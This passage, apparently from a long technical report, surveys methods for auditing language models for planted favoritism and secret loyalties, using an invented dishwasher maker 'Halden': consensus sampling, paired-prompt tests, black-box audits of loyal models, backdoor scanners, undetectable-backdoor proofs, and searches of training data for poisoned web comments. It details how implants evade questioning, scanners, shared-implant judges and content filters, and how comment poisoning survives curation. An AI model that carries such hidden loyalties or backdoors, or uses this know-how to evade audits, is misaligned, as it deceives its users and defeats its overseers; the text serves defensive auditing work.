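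The exact comparison in step 3 does not work for models. Wheeler's method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Training ordinarily begins with random weights and shuffles its examples, so repeating it on the same data produces different weights even without tampering. The auditor has to compare behavior instead, and honest runs differ in behavior too. If Halden's favoritism varied by 3 points among clean runs, an implant that added 2 points would not stand out. Repeating pretraining is also very expensive, unlike recompiling a program.

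Source code also specifies what a program should do, so a compiled program can be checked against it, but training data doesn't specify what a model should do. Even an exact repeat of the training would only show that the data and procedure produce this model. If the favoritism came from the data, the repeat would reproduce it.

Wheeler also considers an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programs written by different people to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler argues that this doesn't undermine the method, because a self-reproducing backdoor is too elaborate to arise in two compilers by accident. The same argument applies to a deliberate loyalty to an obscure principal, but not to a general preference for a well-known company or state, which two models can easily pick up from ordinary text.

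### What several models can guarantee together

An auditor may have several models and no way to tell which are clean. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, show how to get safer answers from such a group without finding out. Their algorithm takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. It picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and looks up the probability that every model gives to that answer. It then accepts the answer with probability

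(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the procedure rejects an answer, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer. It will usually reject an answer that is likely under only one model.

The algorithm's chance of giving an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. This holds for any definition of an unsafe answer, and nobody has to supply one. For example, if two of three models would give some harmful answer 0.01 percent of the time, and the third has a backdoor and gives it half the time, then with s = 2 and R = 20 the limit is 0.2 percent. To defeat this protection, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of the three models.

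The guarantee is much weaker for favoritism, because clean models also recommend Halden. Suppose two unbiased models and one loyal model each name a brand or decline to choose, with the percentages from the earlier example. The unbiased models recommend Halden 18 percent of the time, so with R = 2 the guarantee only limits the group to recommending it at most 36 percent of the time. The algorithm does better than that. Of the answers it gives, about 20 percent name Halden and about 17 percent name each rival, which reduces the tilt from 30 points to about 3. Picking one of the three models at random would leave a tilt of 10 points.

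The method works only if the safe models often give the same answers. Kalai and colleagues tested it on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. The algorithm never returned such a picture, and with R = 4 it always gave an answer. But the two safe sources were the same image model, so they agreed perfectly. Separate language models may almost never give the same long answer the same probability, and the algorithm would then nearly always give no answer. The method is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and short answers.

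Consensus sampling also doesn't identify the compromised model. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes an extension that tries to identify and exclude unsafe models, but it also relies on safe models outnumbering unsafe ones. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of assumption needs its own justification. Shared training data makes it harder to justify. If two of the three models had learned to favor Halden from the same web pages, and the algorithm still assumed that two were safe, its answers would favor Halden by about 20 points.

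## Testing the reference model on its own

An auditor without a trustworthy second model can still test the reference itself. The auditor tries to show that the reference's favoritism toward a given party is within the accepted margin, |F(R)| ≤ δ. This is easiest for favoritism that would appear in ordinary text and hardest for favoritism that would appear only under a rare condition.

### Paired prompts for a base model

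The reference is usually a base model, which continues text instead of answering requests. If asked which dishwasher to buy, it may write more questions. Scoring prepared text, as Graf and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Comparing the probabilities of the names themselves can mislead, because a famous name is more likely than an obscure one in almost any sentence. A better design puts the name e in the opening and compares the same two endings every time:

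D(e) = log P(favorable ending | e) − log P(unfavorable ending | e)

The tilt toward Halden is D(Halden) minus the average D of its four rivals. Suppose that after "Halden dishwashers are" the model gives "reliable" a probability of 6 percent and "unreliable" 1 percent, while for each rival it gives them 3 and 1 percent. With natural logarithms, D is 1.79 for Halden and 1.10 for each rival. The difference of 0.69 means the odds of the favorable ending are twice as high for Halden. The model's completion of a single opening may just repeat an advertisement, so the auditor would average the tilt over several hundred openings.

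Reading a model's probabilities takes much less computing than generating answers, so an auditor can test thousands of companies, parties and states. But if each of 2,000 companies has a 1 percent chance of an unusual score by luck, about 20 will get one, and the auditor will need fresh prompts to recheck them. Real companies also differ in quality, so a high score may only reflect good reviews.

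This test should find a general bias toward a party on the auditor's list, in the languages and topics that the prompts cover. It will miss loyalty to a party that nobody listed, and a preference for Halden that appears only when a hospital is buying. It may also miss a loyalty that leads the model to omit a company's safety recall without praising the company.

Some implants, such as Hu and colleagues' backdoor, rarely show up in a base model. An auditor can partly cover this case by giving a copy of the reference some clean post-training and testing the copy too.

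### Audits of models with known implants

The best evidence on broader tests comes from models in which researchers planted a behavior. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to one politician in Qwen 2.5 assistants with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user wants to take extreme action that would help this politician, the model encourages it. All three models did so in about 70 percent of the test conversations that met these conditions, at most 1 in 100 conversations about other politicians, and at most 1 in 40 where the user had no extreme intent.

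The auditors could converse with the models but not inspect their weights. They worked at five levels of knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows what activates this loyalty.
4. The auditor knows the principal but not what activates the loyalty.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five methods of questioning and collected 30 answers per method from each model. At the first three levels, none of the 1,350 answers from the three models revealed the loyalty. Knowing what activates it didn't help. Knowing the principal helped a little:

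| Method, with the principal known | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing the start of its private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Having it continue text without the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Letting it write the user's messages too | 10% | 0% | 7% |

That comes to about 7, 5 and 9 revealing answers out of 150, so model size made no clear difference.

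Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that plays the user in longer conversations. Its scores for the loyal models were similar to those for the original Qwen models until it was given both the principal and the condition. When Petri had both, human readers found the loyal behavior in 40 to 50 percent of conversations with the loyal models. But they also found it in 70 percent of conversations with the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no implanted loyalty. Helping the principal therefore isn't enough to show that a model is loyal.

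Swapping the principal's name for another politician's gives better evidence. When the principal and the activating condition were both known, the five methods of questioning drew loyal behavior from the 7-billion-parameter model 18 percent of the time for the real principal and 4 to 8 percent for four other politicians. When Petri was given only the principal, swapping names made no meaningful difference. A paired test of a narrow loyalty therefore works only if the prompts also contain the condition that activates it.

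Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal with every plausible condition, but consider a brute-force search too expensive. A search over 200 principals and 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations, which a large developer might be able to afford. The harder problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an attacker might choose.

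These loyalties came from post-training. They activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the prepared tests, so the auditors sometimes had little to find. The results are still discouraging for anyone hoping to show that a model is clean by questioning it. Searching the training data worked better in the same experiments.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports higher detection rates on a wider range of behaviors. The benchmark covers 56 models and 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts.

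The most effective tool raised this to 58 percent. It has another model write up to 100 varied text openings, which the audited model then continues. The tool doesn't use a chat format, so it would also work on a base model. It succeeded in more than 80 percent of attempts on models that had learned their behavior from synthetic documents. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from sample conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

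Synthetic documents resemble poisoned pretraining text more than sample conversations do, which is encouraging. But these documents described the behavior outright, and the models were trained on them after their ordinary training. A behavior implanted through a smaller amount of less explicit text, mixed into trillions of tokens, would probably be harder to elicit.

One of the 14 behaviors is a narrow favoritism in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found it by chatting. When a different tool had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could use the same tool on a reference for ideas about which names and conditions to test.

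Tools that use a model's internals helped on some of the easier models but hurt on the harder ones. Steering models toward honesty lowered overall success to 22.3 percent, partly because the models described faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. Every model in the benchmark has an implant, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

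*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes an earlier exercise in which four human teams audited a model that secretly tried to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. The model had learned about those flaws partly from synthetic documents. Three teams found the objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Someone testing a reference on its own typically has the weights but not the data, so the exercise shows that such an objective can be found, but not how often an auditor in that position would find it.

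### Scanners that need no clean model

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors using only the model's files. It needs no clean model and no guess about the trigger or the behavior. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, often including the trigger.
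2. It searches these outputs for pieces of text that recur.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs: the model pays little attention to the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs sharply from the usual one.
4. It ranks the candidates by how strongly they show these signs.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose backdoor produces varying output, in this case insecure code.

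The scanner has more trouble with favoritism than with either of these. A slant toward Halden takes many forms, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the model learned the backdoor in supervised fine-tuning. Text planted in pretraining makes up a far smaller share of the training data, so it may not appear in a few hundred outputs.

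The scanner also has less to find when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's first step on a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 unprompted outputs had anything to do with it, and a search for recurring text can't do much with one example.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no clean reference and no training data. They trained about 800 backdoored models. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens, plus the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often each caused the unwanted behavior. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. A real auditor would do worse if the trigger weren't on the list.

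One backdoor from Hughes and colleagues makes a model speak badly of Elon Musk when he comes up. At its strongest, it worked in 55 to 100 percent of relevant answers, depending on the model. They call it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because no special token activates it and an auditor who doesn't suspect Musk as the target has no reason to look. But paired prompts that include Musk among other executives should reveal it easily. A trigger scanner and a paired-entity test therefore detect different implants, and an auditor should use both.

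A companion post by the same researchers, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues that auditors can't find a well-made backdoor unless they know what it is for. Ordinary models contain many harmless associations that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish", and a search for any unusual association would turn up many of them. Microsoft's results suggest that the post's claim is too strong for backdoors with fixed outputs. The claim is more convincing for favoritism, where nothing in the form of the answer marks it as an attack.

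Even testers who know the behavior may not be able to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known behavior to a trigger defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

Detecting a backdoor at the moment it activates is easier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to a backdoored model's activations separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99 percent. This means a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers didn't need triggered examples to fit the classifiers. But such a classifier can detect the backdoor only if somebody supplies the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing a reference beforehand.

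### What a passed test is worth

How much a clean result should reassure an auditor depends on how many implants the test catches. Let p be the probability of an implant before the test, d the share of implants that the test catches, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. After a passed test, the probability of an implant is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Take invented figures of p = 5 percent and f = 10 percent. If the test catches 60 percent of implants, a pass lowers the probability to

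0.05 × 0.40 / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 2.3%

If the test catches only 20 percent of implants, a model that passes still has about a 4.5 percent chance of containing one. Even with the better test, a model that fails has only a 24 percent chance of containing an implant, because clean models are so much more common.

Repeating a test helps only if the second one can catch what the first one missed:

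| Tests passed | Probability of an implant |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One that catches 20% | 4.5% |
| One that catches 60% | 2.3% |
| Two that each catch 60%, with independent errors | 1.0% |
| Two that each catch 60% and always agree | 2.3% |

Two sets of prompts that both leave out hospitals will miss the same loyalty if it appears only in hospital settings. If a fifth of possible implants are too narrow for any available test to detect, the probability that the reference has an implanted loyalty stays at about 1 percent even if it passes every test.

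The hardest figure to estimate is d. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, d was 0 when auditors questioned the model without knowing the principal, so a pass would leave the probability at 5 percent. In AuditBench, average success across tools was 51 percent on the easiest group of models and 22 percent on the hardest. None of these models acquired its implant during the original pretraining, so an auditor can't assume these rates hold for a pre-reference implant. For a broad tilt toward a named party, d can be close to 1, because the auditor can measure F directly with enough paired prompts.

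### Judges that share the implant

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so auditors use AI judges. If the judge comes from the same base model as the reference, it may also favor Halden, and could then rate a slanted recommendation as balanced. The test would miss the bias, much as a comparison between two checkpoints misses a bias they share.

Developers often build the monitor that screens a deployed assistant's answers by fine-tuning the assistant's own base model, so one poisoned pretraining run could compromise both the assistant and its monitor. How often an implant would survive the monitor's own training is unknown.

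In ToxScreen, a Llama 3 model judged the tone of answers from several models, some of which were also Llama 3 models. This was reasonable because Hughes and colleagues had planted the backdoors later, in their own copies. The same choice would be risky in a search for favoritism from pretraining.

Lamerton and Roger had a Claude model judge the Qwen models' answers to their questions, and checked every answer it flagged. Only 71 of the 106 flags were right. Checking the flagged answers catches false alarms but not slanted answers that the judge let through, and a judge that shares the implant is likely to let them through. The auditor should therefore also read a random sample of the answers that passed.

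An auditor can test the judge with paired entities too. If swapping "Halden" with a rival's name changes the judge's score for an answer, the judge is biased. The auditor can also replace all the company names with letters before judging, although the rest of the answer may still identify the company. If the auditor only needs to know which brand the answer recommends, a short program can count the names and no judge is needed.

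### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Petrowitsch and colleagues note that backdoors can in principle be made undetectable, so no detector can catch every backdoor. The best-known proofs are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022). These proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and they cover two kinds of auditor.

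The first auditor can query the classifier but not look inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor triggered by a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would mean forging a signature, which no efficient method can do if the signature scheme is secure. An auditor who could read the network might notice the part that checks signatures.

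The second kind of auditor has the whole network and the training data. For this auditor, the proof covers a much simpler type of model, which uses random Fourier features. Its first layer is a set of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only what comes after. The attacker leaves the data and training procedure unaltered but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Without the key to this pattern, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from properly random ones, assuming a certain problem related to lattice cryptography is as hard as experts believe. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different hardness assumption.

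In this second construction, the developer tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the data and the code would not reveal the tampering. An auditor who supplied the random numbers, or could verify how the developer drew them, would defeat this attack.

Later work extends these ideas to language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) proves that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights, if the developer has first scrambled the network with a powerful form of cryptographic obfuscation. Such obfuscation is far from practical for large models. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that a defender with full access to the weights can't activate without the key. This is weaker than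 being undetectable, because the defender might still notice the unusual circuitry.

None of these results shows that ordinary training on poisoned text can produce an undetectable backdoor in a large language model. They apply most directly to an attacker who can alter the model itself, such as an insider, and they depend on a secret key in the input. A loyalty to Halden that activates only on a password could be hidden from an auditor in this way. But an auditor can still measure favoritism that influences ordinary shoppers by asking the model the same questions they ask.

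### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If an auditor can't detect a backdoor, it may still be possible to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove this for some problems in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). The simplest case is one in which the right answer is a linear function f of the input, without a constant term. Instead of asking the model about an input x that might contain a trigger, the user picks a random r, asks about x + r and r, and subtracts:

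f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Both questions look random to the model, so they are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The method works even if the backdoor is undetectable, but only when the correct answers have a known mathematical structure, which is not the case for choosing a dishwasher. Rewording the question might break a trigger that is an exact phrase, but it wouldn't affect a preference for Halden.

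Experiments with language models have had mixed results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialized form of adversarial training that improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, or deleting parts of the network. Removing half of certain components lowered the success rate of refusal-suppressing backdoors from about 21 percent to 7 or 10 percent, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test.

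Pruning worked less well on backdoors that make a model's tone negative, which are closer to favoritism. The same treatment lowered their success rate from 46 to about 26 percent, but it also considerably reduced the models' general knowledge. With 90 percent pruned, the backdoors succeeded 61 to 81 percent of the time, although the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test.

Partial removal could still help an auditor. If a treatment reduced the reference's favoritism from a to a smaller value a′, comparing the untreated suspect with the treated reference would give

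F(S) − F(R′) = a + b − a′

and some of the implant would reappear in the difference. A treatment that brought Halden's tilt in the reference from 30 points down to 10 would expose 20 points that the original comparison missed. The treatment would change much else in the model, however, so the auditor would need to apply it to a model known to be clean to learn which differences it normally causes.

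## Searching the data the reference was trained on

Tests of a reference reveal only the favoritism that a tester manages to bring out. If the favoritism came from text in the training data, an auditor with access to that data can search for the text even when the model passes every test. Olmo 3's developers published its training data, but most commercial developers don't publish theirs, so an outside auditor would usually need the developer's cooperation and separate proof that the disclosed data is complete.

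The auditor can collect the text about one party and judge whether it is slanted, trace the model's answers back to particular passages, or retrain a smaller model without the suspicious text. The evidence gets stronger in that order, because only retraining directly tests whether the text caused the favoritism.

### Collecting the text about one party

Ceron and colleagues could not classify every document in the datasets they studied, so they drew random samples, including about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3. A sample that size is large enough to study migration policy, which many documents discuss. But if only one document in a million mentioned Halden, the sample would probably contain none of those documents.

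The auditor therefore has to search all of the text by name. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes an index that makes this possible for all 4.6 trillion tokens of an Olmo 2 model's training data. The index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so a program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary, and count the matches without reading through the data.

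A language model then labels each passage as favorable, unfavorable or neutral. If S passages are favorable and O unfavorable, the auditor can use the score that Ceron and colleagues used for policies, (S − O) / (S + O), and compare Halden with its four rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search finds this:

| | Documents | Favorable | Unfavorable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | 60,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.67 |
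| Average rival | 50,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 0.20 |

At the rivals' ratio, Halden's 4,000 unfavorable documents would go with about 6,000 favorable ones, so it has some 14,000 more than expected.

The labels will contain mistakes. Ceron and colleagues checked their classifier, GPT-5.4 mini, against 200 documents that people had labeled. On average, 77 percent of the positions it reported were right, and it found 88 percent of the positions in the documents. Mistakes that affect all five companies equally should mostly narrow the gap between them. Swapping the company names, as in the test for biased judges, would show whether the mistakes affect the companies equally.

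The excess praise may come from advertising, or from owners who like their dishwashers. The auditor would next sort the favorable documents by source, date and wording. Suppose 12,000 of them are web pages where a short reader comment praises Halden under an unrelated article, and all the comments date from the same two months. That looks like a campaign, but it may have been aimed at human shoppers, and it doesn't show that the model learned anything from the comments.

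A search of the final data can also miss favoritism that someone created by deleting text. An employee who controls the filters could remove criticism of Halden without planting any text. To detect this, the auditor would have to run the same search on the raw web crawl and check whether the filters dropped more criticism of Halden than of its rivals.

### Tracing answers to training passages

OLMoTrace, the tool that Liu and colleagues built on their index, takes a model's answer and searches the training data for its exact wording. It finds the longest matching phrases, keeps the ones least likely to occur by chance, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. If the reference calls Halden's machines "whisper-quiet on a full load", and that phrase occurs only in the suspicious comments, the auditor has a good lead.

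Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A model can also reproduce an opinion from its training data in different words, so there may be no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a similar problem with computer code. When the names in a passage of code had changed, OLMoTrace found only short matching fragments that many documents share, and no longer ranked the true source first.

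Influence functions don't depend on matching words. They estimate how much a training passage changed the model's prediction of an answer:

influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(passage)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the model's prediction error on a text would change if each weight changed slightly. If the passage and the answer have similar gradients, training on the passage also makes the answer more likely. H describes how the error curves as the weights change, and correcting for it keeps a few sensitive weights from dominating the result. To study favoritism, an auditor could replace the single answer with the paired-prompt score, D(Halden) minus the rivals' average. Passages that make the model more positive about every dishwasher maker would then score near zero.

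Computing this for a whole pretraining corpus takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) did it for an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens, about a thirty-seventh of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Its influence method was worse than a standard keyword ranking at finding passages that stated a given fact, but better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce it. Some of the passages it found never stated the fact and only made a name or a type of answer more familiar. *LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) has since applied influence functions to a 70-billion-parameter model, but only over 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

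Accuracy is a bigger problem than compute. Researchers measure it by training models on different subsets of the data and checking how well a method predicts the differences between the models. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on the pretraining data of small models. The best was the paper's own method, which scored about 0.17 on a model with 1.38 billion parameters. In one example, a larger model was given a sentence about humans trying to shut it down and continued it with a refusal. The method traced this to a legal guide for federal contractors during a government shutdown. The guide may have influenced the wording, or it may only share a word with the answer.

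Repetition makes tracing harder, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a campaign of many similar documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught 4-billion-parameter models invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found under 10 percent. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent.

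Part of the cause is that the usual gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. If p is the probability that the model gives to a word, the gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, so a word predicted with 99 percent confidence counts for only a hundredth of what it otherwise would, even if it is the word that states the fact. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. The improvement is recent, and they measured it on fine-tuning data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which no single method was best at every task.

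Searching for similar text is more reliable, but it finds text whether or not that text affected the model. Dagli and colleagues hid copies of math problems in fine-tuning data and looked for them with a similarity-based method. The method found 90 percent of the copies the model had memorized and 94 percent of those it had not.

For Halden, the auditor could use the name search to find the 60,000 documents and compute influence scores only for those. Li and colleagues' work suggests that this is practical even for a large model. Individual scores would be noisy, but if the 12,000 comments scored much higher on average than other praise of Halden, the auditor would have a good reason to go ahead with retraining.

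### Retraining without the suspicious text

To find out whether the comments caused the tilt, the auditor trains one model on data that includes them and another on the same data without them. Dagli and colleagues call this kind of intervention the gold standard, but repeating it for a large model costs too much, so the auditor would normally use small models. Graf and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on about 52 billion tokens, and each run took roughly 9 hours on four server nodes.

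Shrinking the data makes it hard to decide how many of the 12,000 comments to keep. At 50 tokens each, they come to 600,000 tokens, or about a ten-millionth of a corpus of 5.9 trillion. If the auditor shrinks the whole corpus proportionally to 52 billion tokens, only about 100 comments remain. That may be too few to have any effect if the amount of planted text matters more than its share, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors, and the test would then wrongly clear the comments. If the auditor keeps all 12,000, their share of the data rises more than a hundredfold, and they may have a larger effect on the small model than on the full-size one. It makes sense to run the test both ways.

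With all of the comments kept, their share is close to the lowest poison rate that Graf and colleagues tested, 0.001 percent, which moved their largest base model by 11 points. An experiment on Halden might therefore look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Training data | Average tilt toward Halden |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the 12,000 comments | 12 points |
| Without the 12,000 comments | 2 points |
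| Without 12,000 random comments of the same length | 11 points |

The last row checks that removing just any 12,000 comments doesn't have the same effect. If chance makes the tilt vary by about 3 points between training runs, the averages of two groups of four runs will typically differ by about 2 points, so a drop of 10 is convincing. Four runs for each row would take about four and a half days on the hardware that Graf and colleagues used.

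This result would show that the comments can cause most of the tilt in a small model, but not that they caused all 30 points in the reference, which is larger and was trained on far more other text. It also would not show who wrote the comments or why.

If the tilt did not fall, the comments might be harmless, or the small model might be unable to learn what the reference learned from them. When the suspicious text came late in training, a developer with saved checkpoints can run a better test by going back to the last checkpoint before that text and repeating the rest of the training without it, with the full-size model.

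### Searching without a suspect

The search for Halden began with a name, but an auditor without one can ask a language model to read the training data and flag anything suspicious. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the fine-tuning data for their loyal models. They mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones at three poison fractions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. The prompt didn't mention loyalty or name the politician.

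| Poison fraction | Conversations rated 5 | Planted ones among them | Share planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

This is much better than the same researchers achieved by questioning the models without knowing the principal. They point out that even at the lowest fraction, one flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

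The method would do much worse on a pretraining corpus. Each sample of 100 contained two false alarms, regardless of how much of it was planted text, and the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the planted conversations. If one document in a million were planted, these rates would mean roughly 50,000 false alarms for each planted document found. Six false alarms in total are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even a rate a hundred times lower would mean about 500 false alarms for each planted document found.

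The planted conversations were also easy to recognize, because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. But a careful reader would have no reason to flag a comment that praises a dishwasher. The name search avoids both problems. In the Halden example, the suspicious comments make up half of the 24,000 documents with an opinion about the company, and comparing the company with its rivals reveals them.

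If a filter deletes suspicious text automatically, nobody has to read what it flags, but the size of the dataset is still a problem. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a simple backdoor that needs about 287,000 planted tokens to work. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of planted text, the attacker has to plant 287 million tokens for enough to remain, which is still only 0.00029 percent of the data. Their calculation assumes that the filter never deletes harmless text. A real filter would delete some, and at this scale the losses could make the model worse.

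### How much outside text gets through curation

Developers already filter web text heavily, mainly for quality. To reach their estimate that comments could still carry an attacker's text into about 0.13 percent of crawled pages, Graf and colleagues took saved pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing reader comments with their own test text, and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3. The estimate has three factors:

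- 3.4 percent of the crawled pages had comments.
- 71.9 percent of the test comments were still there after a program had extracted the plain text from the page.
- 5.5 percent of those passed all the filters, which check for things like repetition, language and writing quality.

Multiplying them gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percent. Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, 0.067 percent, is not strictly comparable, since one figure counts crawled pages and the other counts documents left after filtering. The 0.13 percent is also what an attacker could achieve by reaching every page with comments. Many sites require an account or block automated posts, so a real attacker would reach fewer.

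The filters passed 7.2 percent of genuine comments and did little to separate them from planted ones. They evaluate each page as a whole, so one planted comment under a good article has little effect on the result.

When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the pages, about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived. Only 6.7 percent of pages kept a backdoor's trigger, and about 1 percent kept planted gibberish. Rewriting gives some protection against backdoors with odd triggers, but much less against favoritism. It also changes the wording, so the original comment is harder to trace from the model's answers.

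Graf and colleagues suggest several defenses but didn't test them. Developers could strip comments from pages or filter them separately from the article. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from successive crawls to see what visitors have added. Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and moderate repetitive comments. Comparing crawls could also help an auditor after the fact, if someone has kept the older copies. In the Halden example, the comparison would show that thousands of old articles had gained praise for the same company within two months.

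### Text that carries a preference without mentioning it

Searches by name or content rely on the planted text being about the party it favors. They can miss a loyalty passed on through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the text acquires the trait anyway. If the teacher favored Halden, its arithmetic exercises might pass on the preference, although a search for "Halden" would find nothing in them and a human reader would see only arithmetic.

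According to Banerjee and Aarne, this happens only when the teacher and the student derive from the same base model. A reference trained from its own random weights should therefore not pick up a preference this way from another company's model. The risk is greater when a developer builds a new model by continuing to train an old one, as with Apertus 1.5, and some of the new training text comes from an assistant built on the old one. The risk also arises when a model trains on its own output. If someone has compromised the teacher, the preference can pass into the new base model and affect any comparison that uses that model as the reference.

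A compromised teacher can also pass on favoritism by writing text that praises Halden. This doesn't require a shared base model, and a search for Halden's name could find the text. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic text, so that a developer who later discovers a compromised teacher can find everything it produced.

Other attacks get around content filters too. Banerjee and Aarne report that the method in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) defeats even filters whose operators know exactly what the attack is targeting. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) implies that a filter can approve each document and still let a backdoor through, because the model infers the behavior from the documents together. In *Radioactive Secrets*, Bouaziz, Videau and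 colleagues taught models responses that appeared nowhere in the training text by planting less than 0.005 percent of the data. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects subliminal learning, Phantom Transfer or inductive backdoors in training data.

Influence functions could in principle help, since they score a passage by its effect on the weights rather than its subject, but at their present accuracy they probably won't. Retraining works only if the auditor knows which text to remove. Retraining a small model would not test for subliminal learning, because the model would start from new random weights and so share no base model with the teacher. It should not acquire the preference even from the compromised text, and the auditor would wrongly clear that text. The developer would instead have to retrain from the same starting weights as the reference and leave out everything the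 suspected teacher wrote.

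## Verifying how the reference was made

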